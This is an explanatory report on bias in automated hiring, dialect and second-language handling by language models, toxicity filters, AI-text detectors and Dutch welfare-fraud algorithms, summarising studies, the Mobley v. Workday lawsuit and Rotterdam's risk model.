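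When the meaningless labels "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" replaced the names, several models selected Candidate A slightly more often. Once men and women had each label equally often, the models selected men and women at equal rates. But adding a line that stated each candidate's sex increased the models' preference for women.

#### Older and newer models

Gao and colleagues took their human comparison from a field experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), who sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. The companies contacted applicants with distinctively white names 1.6 percentage points more often than similar applicants with distinctively Black names.

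Gao and colleagues gave language models the employer's role. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of profiles that were identical except for the name, and answered "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. A pair affects the result only if its two profiles get different answers:

gap = (pairs where only the white name gets a yes − pairs where only the Black name does) ÷ all pairs

GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, favoured white names by 2.1 percentage points ((953 − 443) ÷ 24,024), slightly more than human employers did. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names by 0.4 to 3.0 points and four showed no clear gap. Two of those nine results could be due to chance, given how many models the researchers tested. Of the 12 newer models tested on sex, ten favoured women and two showed no clear gap.

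The researchers suggest that the later stage of chatbots' training first overcorrected the bias and then came closer to neutrality. OpenAI's models fit this account. The gap went from 2.1 points in favour of white names in GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.6 points in favour of Black names in GPT-4o-mini, and GPT-5.4-mini had no clear gap on race or sex. But the researchers did not test the effect of training directly, and they included only one model from 2023.

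If the explanation is right, it may also account for Wilson and Caliskan's results. Their embedding models were built from a model trained only to predict text, and were then trained further, mostly to match documents.

The explanation fits less well with the lower scores that An and colleagues found for Black men, since most of the models they tested dated from 2024. Averaging may be part of the reason, because Gao and colleagues' main measure of the racial gap combines men and women. A model that favoured Black women and penalised Black men by the same amount would show no gap on that measure.

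#### What a small gap can hide

Names can change many individual decisions even when the gap between groups is small. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave different answers to the two profiles in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total. About 2,180 of those differences favoured the Black name and 1,460 the white name. Most of them cancelled out, leaving a gap of 3.0 points, but this does not help an applicant who is rejected because of their name. Of the newer models, Google's Gemma-4-31B changed its answer least often, but it still did so in 547 pairs.

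The prompt in this test also gave the models only the company, job title, location and date, with no description of the work. OpenAI's GPT-5 models ran with hidden reasoning turned off. An employer who supplies a full job description and lets the model reason might find a larger or smaller gap.

Amazon's tool might have passed a test that changed only the applicant's name, because the penalties Reuters reported were for words and colleges elsewhere on the CV. To find that kind of bias, a researcher has to vary other parts of the CV too, or examine what happened to real applicants.

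### Models that prefer their own writing

Applicants now use language models to write their CVs, and employers use them to assess those CVs. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found that language models tend to choose CVs they wrote over those written by people or other models, even after controlling for the quality of the content. In simulations of hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own CVs. For example, if 10 in 100 applicants who wrote their own CVs were shortlisted, 12 to 16 in 100 of those who used the employer's model would be.

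The preference is a shortcut, because a CV's style reveals which tool wrote it, not how well the applicant would do the job. It becomes proxy bias if some groups use the employer's model less than others. For example, older applicants would be at a disadvantage if they were less likely to use a chatbot or used a different one.

Language models' preference for their own writing also complicates experiments on hiring. Language models wrote the CVs in Rozado's study, and some of those models later judged them. This doesn't explain the main result, because each CV appeared under both a man's and a woman's name, so any preference for its style helped both names equally.

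### Four million real applications

Paired tests use invented applicants, and companies rarely let outsiders see what their software did to real ones. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses data on real applicants from pymetrics, a company that sells screening software. The data cover 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. The researchers' agreement with pymetrics did not let the company edit or veto the research.

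Pymetrics' software assesses applicants on how they play 12 or 16 online games, not on their CVs. The games are supposed to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model therefore uses who already has the job as a proxy for who would do it well. Like searching for CVs that resemble those of existing staff, this can favour groups that the employer has hired before.

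The model scores each applicant from 0 to 1 and recommends those above 0.5. It recommended about 58% of applicants for the average position. Since the average position attracted 2,404 applications, the researchers assume that applicants who weren't recommended were probably rejected, but they don't know how each employer used the results. The section on human review covers how such recommendations affect recruiters.

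#### How pooling hid the gaps

pymetrics tries to remove bias from its models, and earlier research by its staff had found no gaps large enough to prompt an investigation. The pooled data support that finding. The software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule.

But US guidelines apply that rule to each job, so Bommasani and colleagues repeated the calculation for every position with enough data. They counted a position as having adverse impact only if it failed the rule and the difference was statistically significant. Because testing hundreds of positions will produce some significant results by chance, they also corrected for multiple tests. This reduced the share of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants from 17.6% to 10.6%.

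| Measure | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended, all positions pooled | 52.5% | 53.3% |
| Ratio to the white rate, pooled | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.7% | 18.5% |
| Extra recommendations if rates had matched the most selected group's | 11,513 | 29,320 |

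In the paper, the 26% and 15% are shares of applications, but Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, describes them as shares of applicants.

Pooling results across jobs can hide a large gap in one of them. In an invented example, ten jobs each receive 100 Black and 100 white applicants, and the software recommends 60% of the white applicants for every job. It recommends 57% of the Black applicants for nine of the jobs but only 30% for the tenth. The Black applicants' rate is half the white applicants' rate for the tenth job, but the pooled rates are 54.3% and 60%, a ratio of about 0.9. Stanford HAI gives a different example, in which a preference for Black applicants in warehouse jobs cancels out a bias against them in finance. Dilution, as in the first example, probably explains more of the actual result than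 cancellation does, because only 0.5% of positions had adverse impact against white applicants.

The study probably missed some affected positions, because only about 40% of applicants reported their race and the researchers left out positions where fewer than 30 people had done so. They also had no measure of how well applicants would have done the job, so they could not tell whether the games measured something relevant or whether a fairer test would have worked as well.

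There is no purely human baseline for these figures. Bommasani and colleagues note that Kline, Rose and Walters found discrimination against distinctively Black names in 7% of positions. That is lower than 10.6%, but a paired test of names and a count of real outcomes measure different things. Some of the companies in the field experiment may also have used screening software. For both reasons, the comparison can't show whether pymetrics was more or less biased than the recruiters it replaced.

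#### Rejected everywhere

When many employers buy from one vendor, the same applicant may fail with all of them. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendations from the vendor pymetrics. Among those who applied to ten, 4% received none.

Suppose that every position independently rejected 41.8% of its applicants, the average in the data. The chance of rejection from all of k positions would be:

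0.418ᵏ

This gives about 3% for four positions and 0.02% for ten. Real positions have different rejection rates, so Bommasani and colleagues calculated a more careful baseline using each position's own rate. The observed share of people rejected everywhere was significantly above that baseline for every number of applications.

One reason is that pymetrics stores applicants' gameplay and reuses it for any application in the next 330 days. Models that give similar weight to the same features will then tend to reject the same people. The researchers also found 42 models in use at more than one company.

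Bommasani and colleagues then compared this pattern with callbacks in Kline, Rose and Walters's field experiment, where rejections matched what independent decisions would produce. The comparison is weakened by the experiment's use of fictitious applicants with CVs designed to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so even independent recruiters with good judgement would reject some of the same people. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that, without data on applicants' quality, they cannot separate this effect from the effect of using one vendor.

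Their simulation offers some evidence that these applicants were suitable for at least one job. They ran 939 applicants through 495 pymetrics models, and even the person with the fewest recommendations got 52. But nobody applies for every job. When the simulation limited people to positions connected to those they had applied for, they had to apply to 25 before the chance of being rejected for all of them fell below 0.1%. If the decisions had been independent, ten applications would have been enough.

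### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known American lawsuit over hiring software also involves pymetrics, though the defendant is Workday, whose platform employers use to collect and process job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He had applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform since 2017, and every employer had rejected him. Some rejections came outside business hours or within an hour of his application, according to Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, a history of the case. He inferred that software had made the decisions.

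Other plaintiffs later joined, and the suit now alleges discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. According to Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools*, the plaintiffs argue that software can infer these traits from correlated variables even if nobody supplies them. They also allege that a connector in Workday's software uses pymetrics models trained only on a company's existing staff. Workday told the court that the connector only gives employers access to other companies' AI. The results for pymetrics are therefore not evidence about Workday's own features.

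One of those features, Candidate Skills Match, extracts skills from a job posting and an application, compares them, and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair", "low" or "unable to score".

#### What the court has decided

In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the intentional discrimination claims against Workday but allowed the disparate impact claims to continue. She relied on the allegation that employers had handed part of their hiring to Workday's tools, which recommended some candidates and rejected others.

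On 16 May 2025, Judge Lin gave preliminary approval for the age claim against Workday to proceed as a collective action, which applicants aged 40 and over can choose to join. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) describes the standard for this approval as "loosely akin to a plausibility standard". The approval immediately let the plaintiffs notify other applicants. Workday objected that the group might include "hundreds of millions" of people, but Lin held that allegedly widespread discrimination was no reason to withhold notice.

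Workday then argued that the federal law on age discrimination does not let job applicants bring disparate impact claims. Lin rejected this argument on 6 March 2026, as the trade publication HR Dive (2026) reported. In July, she refused to let Workday appeal that ruling immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

The March ruling also dismissed a disability claim by a cancer survivor with asthma, because the plaintiffs had not explained how the software could disadvantage her. They later argued that it could do so by using interruptions in employment, medical leave, and patterns consistent with treatment and recovery as proxies. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Lin let the claim proceed on 22 June, along with claims under California law. She dismissed a claim of discrimination against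 an Asian American applicant because the plaintiffs did not have permission to add it, so she did not decide whether such discrimination occurred.

None of these rulings decides whether Workday's tools discriminate. They establish only that the plaintiffs may try to prove it.

#### Workday's defence

By September 2026, the plaintiffs were also seeking a class action, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Workday opposed the class action on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes both filings.

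Workday calls itself a software vendor "that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says two companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on. It also argues that, for the great majority of the 15,000 applicants, there is no evidence that the AI ever scored them. This is a serious objection to a collective action, because only applicants whom the software scored, sorted, ranked or screened can be members.

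Workday also points out that the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. If the software caused the rejections, one would expect a higher rejection rate at the 112. But people who joined the case after being rejected almost everywhere are a poor sample for this comparison, because their rejection rate could hardly be higher. A better test would compare all applicants at both kinds of employer, taking their ages and qualifications into account.

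The plaintiffs don't have the data needed for that test. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the records obtained for the case do not include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation. The missing ages make the claim harder to prove, but software could still respond to age through a graduation date or career length.

In its defence, Workday also told HR Dive that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits like race, age, or disability". Even if this is true, qualifications can act as proxies for those traits. Workday also says it tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups, and the results of those tests would be more relevant than a list of the traits its technology ignores.

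Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027 and must decide whether the applicants can pursue their claims together. If she breaks up the age collective, each person who joined it would have to continue alone and show what the software did with their own applications.

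## How do systems treat people who write in a dialect or a second language?

Most paired tests of CVs change only the applicant's name. But grammar and vocabulary also reveal where people come from, and a system that reads their writing may misunderstand it and may then rate the writer lower.

Most of the evidence concerns African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. In "he be working", for example, "be" means that he works regularly. More than 30 million people speak the dialect, according to *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), which also measures how often models misread it. The researchers translated 17,479 tweets from the dialect into standard English and asked six models whether each version was positive, negative or neutral. The answer differed between the two versions for 15% to 53% of the tweets, depending on the model. Faulty translations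 explain some of this, but probably not most of it. For Google's Gemma 3, the share fell from 15% to 13% when the researchers kept only tweets whose label stayed the same after translation into standard English and back.

### Same meaning, different dialect

Linguists study attitudes to dialects with the matched-guise technique, in which people listen to recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers' character. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted the technique to language models in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They were the first to demonstrate covert dialect bias, in which dialect alone leads to worse judgements of a speaker, with no group named.

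They inserted a tweet into a sentence such as "A person who says '…' tends to be" and recorded how likely the model thought each possible next word was. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its standard version begins "I am so happy". For each word they compared the two versions:

association = average of log (probability after the dialect version ÷ probability after the standard version)

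A positive result means that the model gives the word a higher probability after the dialect version than after the standard one. If the probability of "lazy" is 0.2% after the dialect version and 0.1% after the standard one, the ratio is 2 and its logarithm is 0.69. Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, with 2,019 pairs of dialect and standard versions and with unmatched tweets in each dialect.

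GPT-4 associated the dialect most strongly with the words "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the prompt instead named African Americans, the top words were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". The models were also less likely to associate speakers of the dialect with jobs in general. The jobs they linked least to the dialect, such as professor and psychologist, mostly require a degree, while those they linked most to it included cook, soldier and guard.

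The study's preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), also describes imaginary trials in which the models were given only a tweet by the defendant, with no evidence about guilt. The models convicted 68.7% of the time when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For defendants guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty over life in prison 27.7% of the time when the tweet was in African American English and 22.8% when it was in standard English. No court decides cases this way, but the experiment shows what a model does when it has to give an answer and has almost nothing to go on except how someone writes.

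Hofmann and colleagues tested Appalachian English and text with random errors, and found that a general penalty for unusual writing did not explain the result. Each of eight features of African American English, such as "finna" (about to) or leaving out "is", also triggered the stereotypes on its own.

Training on human feedback improved what models wrote about African Americans when the group was named, but not the words they linked to the dialect. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability of the words linked to African Americans rose from −0.2 in GPT-3 to 1.0 in GPT-3.5, its successor trained on human feedback. The average for the words linked to the dialect was −1.1 in GPT-3 and −1.0 in GPT-3.5, a difference that could be due to chance. Larger models understood the dialect better than smaller ones but showed more prejudice against its speakers.

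Newer models have the same problem. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, by giving them 15 short self-introductions in both dialects and asking yes/no questions about the introductions.

| Question | Change in "yes" answers for the dialect version | Models with a lower rate |
|---|---|---|
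| Is the tone professional? | −77 points | 19 of 19 |
| Is the speaker educated? | −69 points | 19 of 19 |
| Is the person hireable? | −31 points | 19 of 19 |
| Is the person intelligent? | −18 points | 16 of 19 |

Informal writing may really have a less professional tone, so the first row is partly a fair description, but the last row is not. In a separate experiment, all 19 models rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with white names. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the bias that auditors can most easily check. The direction of the dialect gaps is more certain than their size, because Törnberg created the 15 introductions by systematically adding dialect features, and most people's cover letters probably contain fewer.

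### Larger gaps in side-by-side comparisons

To make a shortlist, employers may ask a model to compare applicants. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, tested how such comparisons affect dialect bias, using the same 2,019 pairs of tweets. Three models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, which formed six opposing pairs such as intelligence and stupidity. The models were Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model that the paper calls GPT-4.0-mini. Each model rated every tweet five times, and the researchers used the most common rating.

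The main measure was Cohen's d:

d = average difference between the two versions' ratings ÷ standard deviation of those differences

If the standard version scores 0.3 points higher on average and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.5, d is 0.6. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

When the models rated each tweet separately, the standard versions got better ratings on nearly every trait. The gap was among the largest for being articulate, with a d of 0.59 to 0.69 in all three models, and smallest for determination, at under 0.2. When the models saw both versions together, most of the gaps grew. DeepSeek-V3's d rose by 52% on average and exceeded 0.5 on 11 traits, up from eight.

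In the hiring experiments with names, a small fixed preference could decide comparisons between nearly equal CVs. Here the ratings themselves diverged. A likely reason is that the two tweets mean the same thing, so a model can tell them apart only by dialect. Real applicants differ in other ways, which may weaken the effect. The effect was also inconsistent in other versions of Llama, so an employer would have to test the particular model it uses.

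#### An attempt at repair

Kondapally and colleagues tried to remove the bias from Llama-3.1-8B by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further. They trained it to give each dialect tweet the rating it had already given the standard version. When the model then rated tweets separately, the gap between the dialect and standard versions shrank for half of the traits but grew for several others. In side-by-side comparisons, the gap shrank for four traits and grew for eight, including intelligence and articulation.

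The training used only separate ratings, which may be why it helped less with comparisons. Telling the models to be fair sometimes worked better than fine-tuning, but the results varied with the wording of the instruction and between runs.

### Does it help to name the dialect?

Kondapally and colleagues also told the models which dialect each tweet was in. When the models gave separate ratings, this made little difference overall, though it slightly reduced the bias in Llama and DeepSeek. In side-by-side comparisons, it increased the bias in DeepSeek and the OpenAI model. The researchers say this contradicts Hofmann and colleagues, who found much more favourable associations when they named a group.

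However, Hofmann and colleagues named a group of people, African Americans, while Kondapally and colleagues named a way of writing and left the tweet in the prompt. A model could have learned to describe the group positively and still associate the dialect's name with bad English. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) support the second finding in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*. They tested seven regional dialects, such as Bavarian, and found that naming the dialect produced more bias than using it.

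Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, compared how chatbots respond to users who state their identity and users who write in a dialect. They asked two small open models to complete 2,219 sentences about gender, race, religion and politics. In some requests, the user claimed to be a Black, white or Singaporean man. In others, the user stated no identity and wrote the instruction in African American English, Singaporean English or standard English. Only one model, Gemma-3-12B, ever refused. It was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a user who claimed to be Black than one who claimed to be white, but it rarely refused requests in dialect, an effect Haq and Saldías call a "dialect jailbreak".

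That name overstates the finding. Of the 1,743 responses counted as refusals, only 38 declined on policy grounds. The rest were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt. The fairest comparison for the dialect is the standard English request with no stated identity. That request got 95 evasions and the African American English one got 116, so the dialect did not make the model more willing to help. The effect of stating an identity is better supported, since the user who claimed to be Black got 630 evasions, the most of any profile.

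### Why models know the dialect so poorly

Haq and Saldías point to how little African American English there is in training data, citing figures from *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025). Deas and colleagues searched 12 public collections of training text and found the dialect in 0.007% to 0.18% of documents. Their baseline, a collection of educational web pages, had even less.

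Much of that text doesn't represent how people really speak. Three native speakers checked a sample from one large collection, C4, and saw no features of the dialect in more than half of the documents that software had flagged. They thought 51% of the documents that did contain such features were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Some were posts in which companies imitated the dialect to sell things.

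Developers make the shortage of dialect text worse when they filter training data. Of 16 automatic filters for language, toxicity or quality, 13 were more likely to discard African American English than the English associated with white Americans. Phrases such as "he be working" are rare in the remaining text, so training rarely corrects a model for misreading them. Hofmann and colleagues add that web text includes parodies of the dialect, and that developers remove open racism from their models but have no similar step for prejudice against a dialect.

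Later training with reward models can add to the bias. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models matched human preferences 4% less accurately on average for African American English, and often scored it below the mainstream version. None of these studies could examine the private data behind the leading commercial models.

### Toxicity filters

Online platforms use toxicity filters to find abusive posts, and some employers run software over applicants' social media. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) recounts a 2019 study in which Maarten Sap and colleagues showed that filters trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in African American English. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) cites the same research as finding that filters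 wrongly flagged up to 46% of inoffensive tweets in the dialect.

Much of the fault lay in the labels, which came from crowd workers whom developers paid to mark posts as offensive or not. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) notes that people who don't speak the dialect are overrepresented among such workers. Those people mistook its ordinary words and grammar for abuse. When Sap and colleagues told workers which dialect a tweet was probably in, the workers were less likely to call it offensive.

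Ignorance was only part of the problem. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), workers who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate posts in the dialect as toxic, while workers' own race made no difference. Recruiting more Black workers might not be enough to fix the labels. Even with perfect labels, a filter could use the dialect as a proxy for abuse if it was more common in a dataset's abusive posts than in its other posts.

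The bias still appears in newer tests. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested toxic-bert, a widely used filter, and found that its average toxicity score was 1.8 times as high for African American English as for standard English. The number of harmless posts this would remove depends on the score at which a platform steps in. Of the 19 language models Törnberg tested, 18 were more likely to label a message toxic in its dialect version, by an average of 9 points. Less is known about the filters that companies sell. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) audited five of them and found a related shortcut: they often relied on words for groups, such as "black", to detect hate speech.

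A low false positive rate does not prove that a filter treats a group well. A filter that could not process a language, and so flagged nothing in it, would have a false positive rate of zero but would miss all the abuse directed at that language's speakers. Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for the safety company Tuteliq, therefore measured how well five open systems separated harmful messages from harmless ones with similar wording in 11 languages. The systems did worse than native speakers in 51 of the 55 pairings of system and language.

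### False accusations of using AI

Schools and universities use detectors to check whether a chatbot wrote a student's text. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (Liang, 2025) describes a 2023 experiment in which Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on two sets of essays. Chinese students had written 91 of the essays for the TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language, and American 13- and 14-year-olds had written the other 88. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American essays as AI-written. All seven detectors flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays.

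The explanation at the time was that many detectors relied on perplexity, a measure of how much a text surprises a language model. With N words in the text:

surprise = −(1 ÷ N) × sum of log P(each word, given the words before it)

perplexity = e^surprise

Chatbots tend to choose likely words, so their text has low perplexity, which a detector can treat as a sign of machine writing. But people with a limited vocabulary also choose common words. In *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) measured an average surprise of 2.50 for the TOEFL essays and 2.99 for the American ones. These correspond to perplexities of about 12 and 20, meaning the model was about as uncertain of each next word as if there were 12 or 20 equally likely options.

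Al Ali and colleagues then tested whether the bias also exists in Czech and found that it does not. Essays by foreign learners of Czech were less predictable than those by native speakers, because Czech has many word endings to get wrong and misspelt words are improbable. A commercial detector, Plagramme, wrongly flagged 2% of the learners' essays and 1% of the native speakers'.

On the English essays from 2023, the same detector flagged 23% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. That is much lower than 61%, but it still means false accusations against about 21 of the 91 writers. Perplexity cannot explain the remaining gap, because it had almost no correlation with the detector's scores. Differences in the writers' ages and topics may explain some of it.

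Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, avoided that problem by comparing each text with its edited version. The texts were academic manuscripts written by non-native speakers and corrected by a native-speaking editor. They came from Wordvice, an editing company that employs one of the three researchers. The figures below are for manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, which the researchers treat as written without AI.

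| Detector | Wrongly flagged before editing | Wrongly flagged after editing |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

These are five of the 13 detectors, all publicly available and used with their default settings. A detector that flags everything is useless, but it doesn't single out any group. The study included no manuscripts by native speakers, so it can't show whether they fare better or worse than second-language writers. It does show that a human editor can raise or lower a writer's risk of being accused, depending on which detector the university uses.

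Leading commercial detectors now wrongly label human writing as AI-written less often. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that GPTZero and Pangram rarely labelled admissions essays from before ChatGPT as AI-written. Their error rates were much higher if a "mixed" label also counted as AI use. The published rates do not separate applicants by first language.

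For people writing in a second language, the bigger risk may now be using AI to correct their English. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested published abstracts that AI had lightly edited. The detector Pangram flagged 64–80% of them, and another, GPTZero, flagged 38–49%. AI did edit the text, so these labels are not strictly wrong, but many universities allow such editing. By contrast, more than 96% of the AI rewrites that the detectors had caught went undetected after being processed to seem human.

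### Essay marks and speech transcripts

Whether a system should penalise unusual grammar depends on what it is supposed to measure. The TOEFL is meant to test command of standard English, but a history exam is not. Automated essay scoring makes it hard to separate command of standard English from whatever else an exam is meant to test, because developers train the software on marks from human examiners, who may have marked pupils down for dialect.

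In 2012, Brent Bridgeman and colleagues at ETS, which runs the TOEFL, compared its scoring program, e-rater, with human examiners. The scores were similar for most groups, but e-rater gave higher scores than the examiners to writers from mainland China, who were writing in a second language, and lower scores to African Americans. E-rater scored measurable features such as grammar, vocabulary and length, which can differ between groups even when examiners consider their essays equally good. The comparison predates language models, but Törnberg's finding that all 19 models rated dialect speakers as less educated gives schools a reason to test a chatbot before letting it mark essays. His texts were introductions, not exam answers.

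In spoken interviews, a system can make mistakes before any model judges the answer. The usual measure is the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words actually spoken

In 2020, Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested speech recognition from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Black and white Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The researchers attributed the gap mainly to how the systems processed pronunciation and rhythm, a problem that probably arose because the training recordings included too few Black speakers.

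Speech recognition has changed a great deal since 2020, so these rates should not be applied to today's products. Newer research does not always cover differences between dialects. *Factors modulating perception and production of speech by AI tools*, a study of Amazon's Alexa and its speech generator Polly, used only speakers of a variety of English associated with white people in the Midwest and left other dialects to future work.

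If an employer's software still has this gap, a model that scores the transcripts has less reliable evidence about Black applicants. As Aigner and Cain showed, that alone can lower a group's hiring rate, even if the model isn't biased against the dialect.

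## What happened when governments scored people for fraud and crime?

Companies rarely let outsiders examine the software they use to judge people, but public bodies sometimes have to answer records requests. Journalists have used such requests to obtain fraud models from two Dutch cities and thousands of crime risk scores from a sheriff's office in Florida.

### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

Rotterdam pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people. From 2017 to 2021, the city used a machine-learning model, originally from the consulting firm Accenture, to help decide whom to investigate for fraud. Lighthouse Reports, a journalism organisation, spent two years obtaining the model and its code, and examined them with the magazine WIRED. The Pulitzer Center reprinted WIRED's article, *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023). The city refused to release the training data, but accidentally left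 them in the code of a page of charts it sent the journalists.

The model turned 315 features of each person into a score between 0 and 1. The city ranked people by score, and those in the top tenth risked an investigation. The city investigated about 1,000 people a year. Some only had to show documents such as bank statements, while others had home visits in which investigators reportedly went through laundry and counted toothbrushes.

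#### What counted as fraud

The training data covered 12,707 people whom the city had already investigated, about half of whom had broken the rules. The city wanted to find fraud, but the label covered any breach, deliberate or not. Rotterdam says many breaches happen because the law requires people to report small changes in their household or finances immediately, through a process many of them don't understand. Someone who reads Dutch badly is more likely to make that kind of mistake, and so to get the same label as someone who committed fraud.

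The city had found these people through random checks, anonymous tips and themed checks, such as investigating all the men in one postcode. This creates the selective labels problem again. If most investigations of women began with tips, and tips uncovered more breaches than random checks did, the model would learn to give women higher risk scores. Random checks found a breach in about 21% of cases, whereas half the cases in the training data had one. The data also included 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880. Yet age was the model's most important feature, and being young raised a person's score.

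#### Language skills and caseworkers' impressions

The model had no feature for race, ethnicity or place of birth, but about 20 features concerned language. To measure their effect, Lighthouse Reports made two copies of the data on more than 12,000 people, changing only the language features so that everyone had poor Dutch in one copy and good Dutch in the other. People were 2.22 times as likely to be put in the high-risk group with poor Dutch as with good Dutch. The same test for sex found that women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be put in that group.

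Another 54 features recorded caseworkers' impressions, such as whether a person's clothes and make-up suited a job application. Caseworkers could also write comments, but the model received only a 1 for a comment and a 0 for a blank field. "Shows no desire to achieve results" therefore had the same effect as "shows desire to achieve results". The caseworkers' manual did not tell them that their notes affected the score. People with weak Dutch were less likely to have a comment about their attitude, so the attitude field became a proxy for language. In one of Lighthouse Reports' test profiles, the missing comment slightly raised the score.

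#### From the middle of the list to an investigation

WIRED started with a typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam. His rank was 16,815 on a list where anyone with a rank above 27,000 could face an investigation. The journalists then changed his details step by step to match two invented people, a single mother and a migrant from Iraq.

| Change to the typical man | Places closer to investigation | New position |
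|---|---|---|
| **Single mother:** is a woman | 4,542 | 21,357 |
| Has two children | 2,134 | 23,491 |
| Is single after a long relationship | 3,267 | 26,758 |
| Struggles to pay bills | 1,959 | 28,717 |
| **Migrant:** speaks Arabic and not Dutch | 3,396 | 20,211 |
| Shares a flat in a mostly migrant area | 5,245 | 25,456 |
| Has a caseworker who doubts he will find work | 3,290 | 28,746 |

None of these facts is evidence of fraud, and several are reasons why people need welfare. How much each fact changes the score depends on the facts added before it, because the model combined 500 decision trees, each a series of checks in which the result of one determines the next. Being male could even raise some people's scores.

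The city's own evaluation found that the model was 50% better at finding fraud than choosing people at random. If that held for everyone on welfare, about 68% of the people it flagged would not have broken a rule. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the evaluation, called the model "essentially random guessing", which seems too harsh if the 50% figure is right.

Rotterdam would not release the outcomes of its investigations by group. Without them, nobody outside the city government can calculate false positive rates for women or for people with poor Dutch, or tell whether these groups broke the rules more often. But the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers selecting people as high risk because of their language to be indirect discrimination by origin. The city paused the model in 2021, after outside auditors warned that some of its data could produce biased results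 and that people could not find out whether it had flagged them. The city later accepted that the language features were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background.

### Nationality and the childcare benefits scandal

Rotterdam's model picked up origin through language, but the Dutch national government had used nationality itself in an algorithm that built risk profiles of parents who claimed childcare benefits. Its use became public in 2019. According to Lighthouse Reports, the Dutch Data Protection Authority criticised the model for using features such as whether a parent was a Dutch national. Dutch equality law protects nationality, so the model used a protected characteristic without needing a proxy. The program at St George's likewise used applicants' sex directly.

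Officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The accusations put families into debt and some into poverty, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. These figures come from Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a reprint of an MIT Technology Review article, and cover the harm from the whole campaign against these parents. The model was only one of the ways officials chose whom to investigate, and it is unclear how much of the harm it caused.

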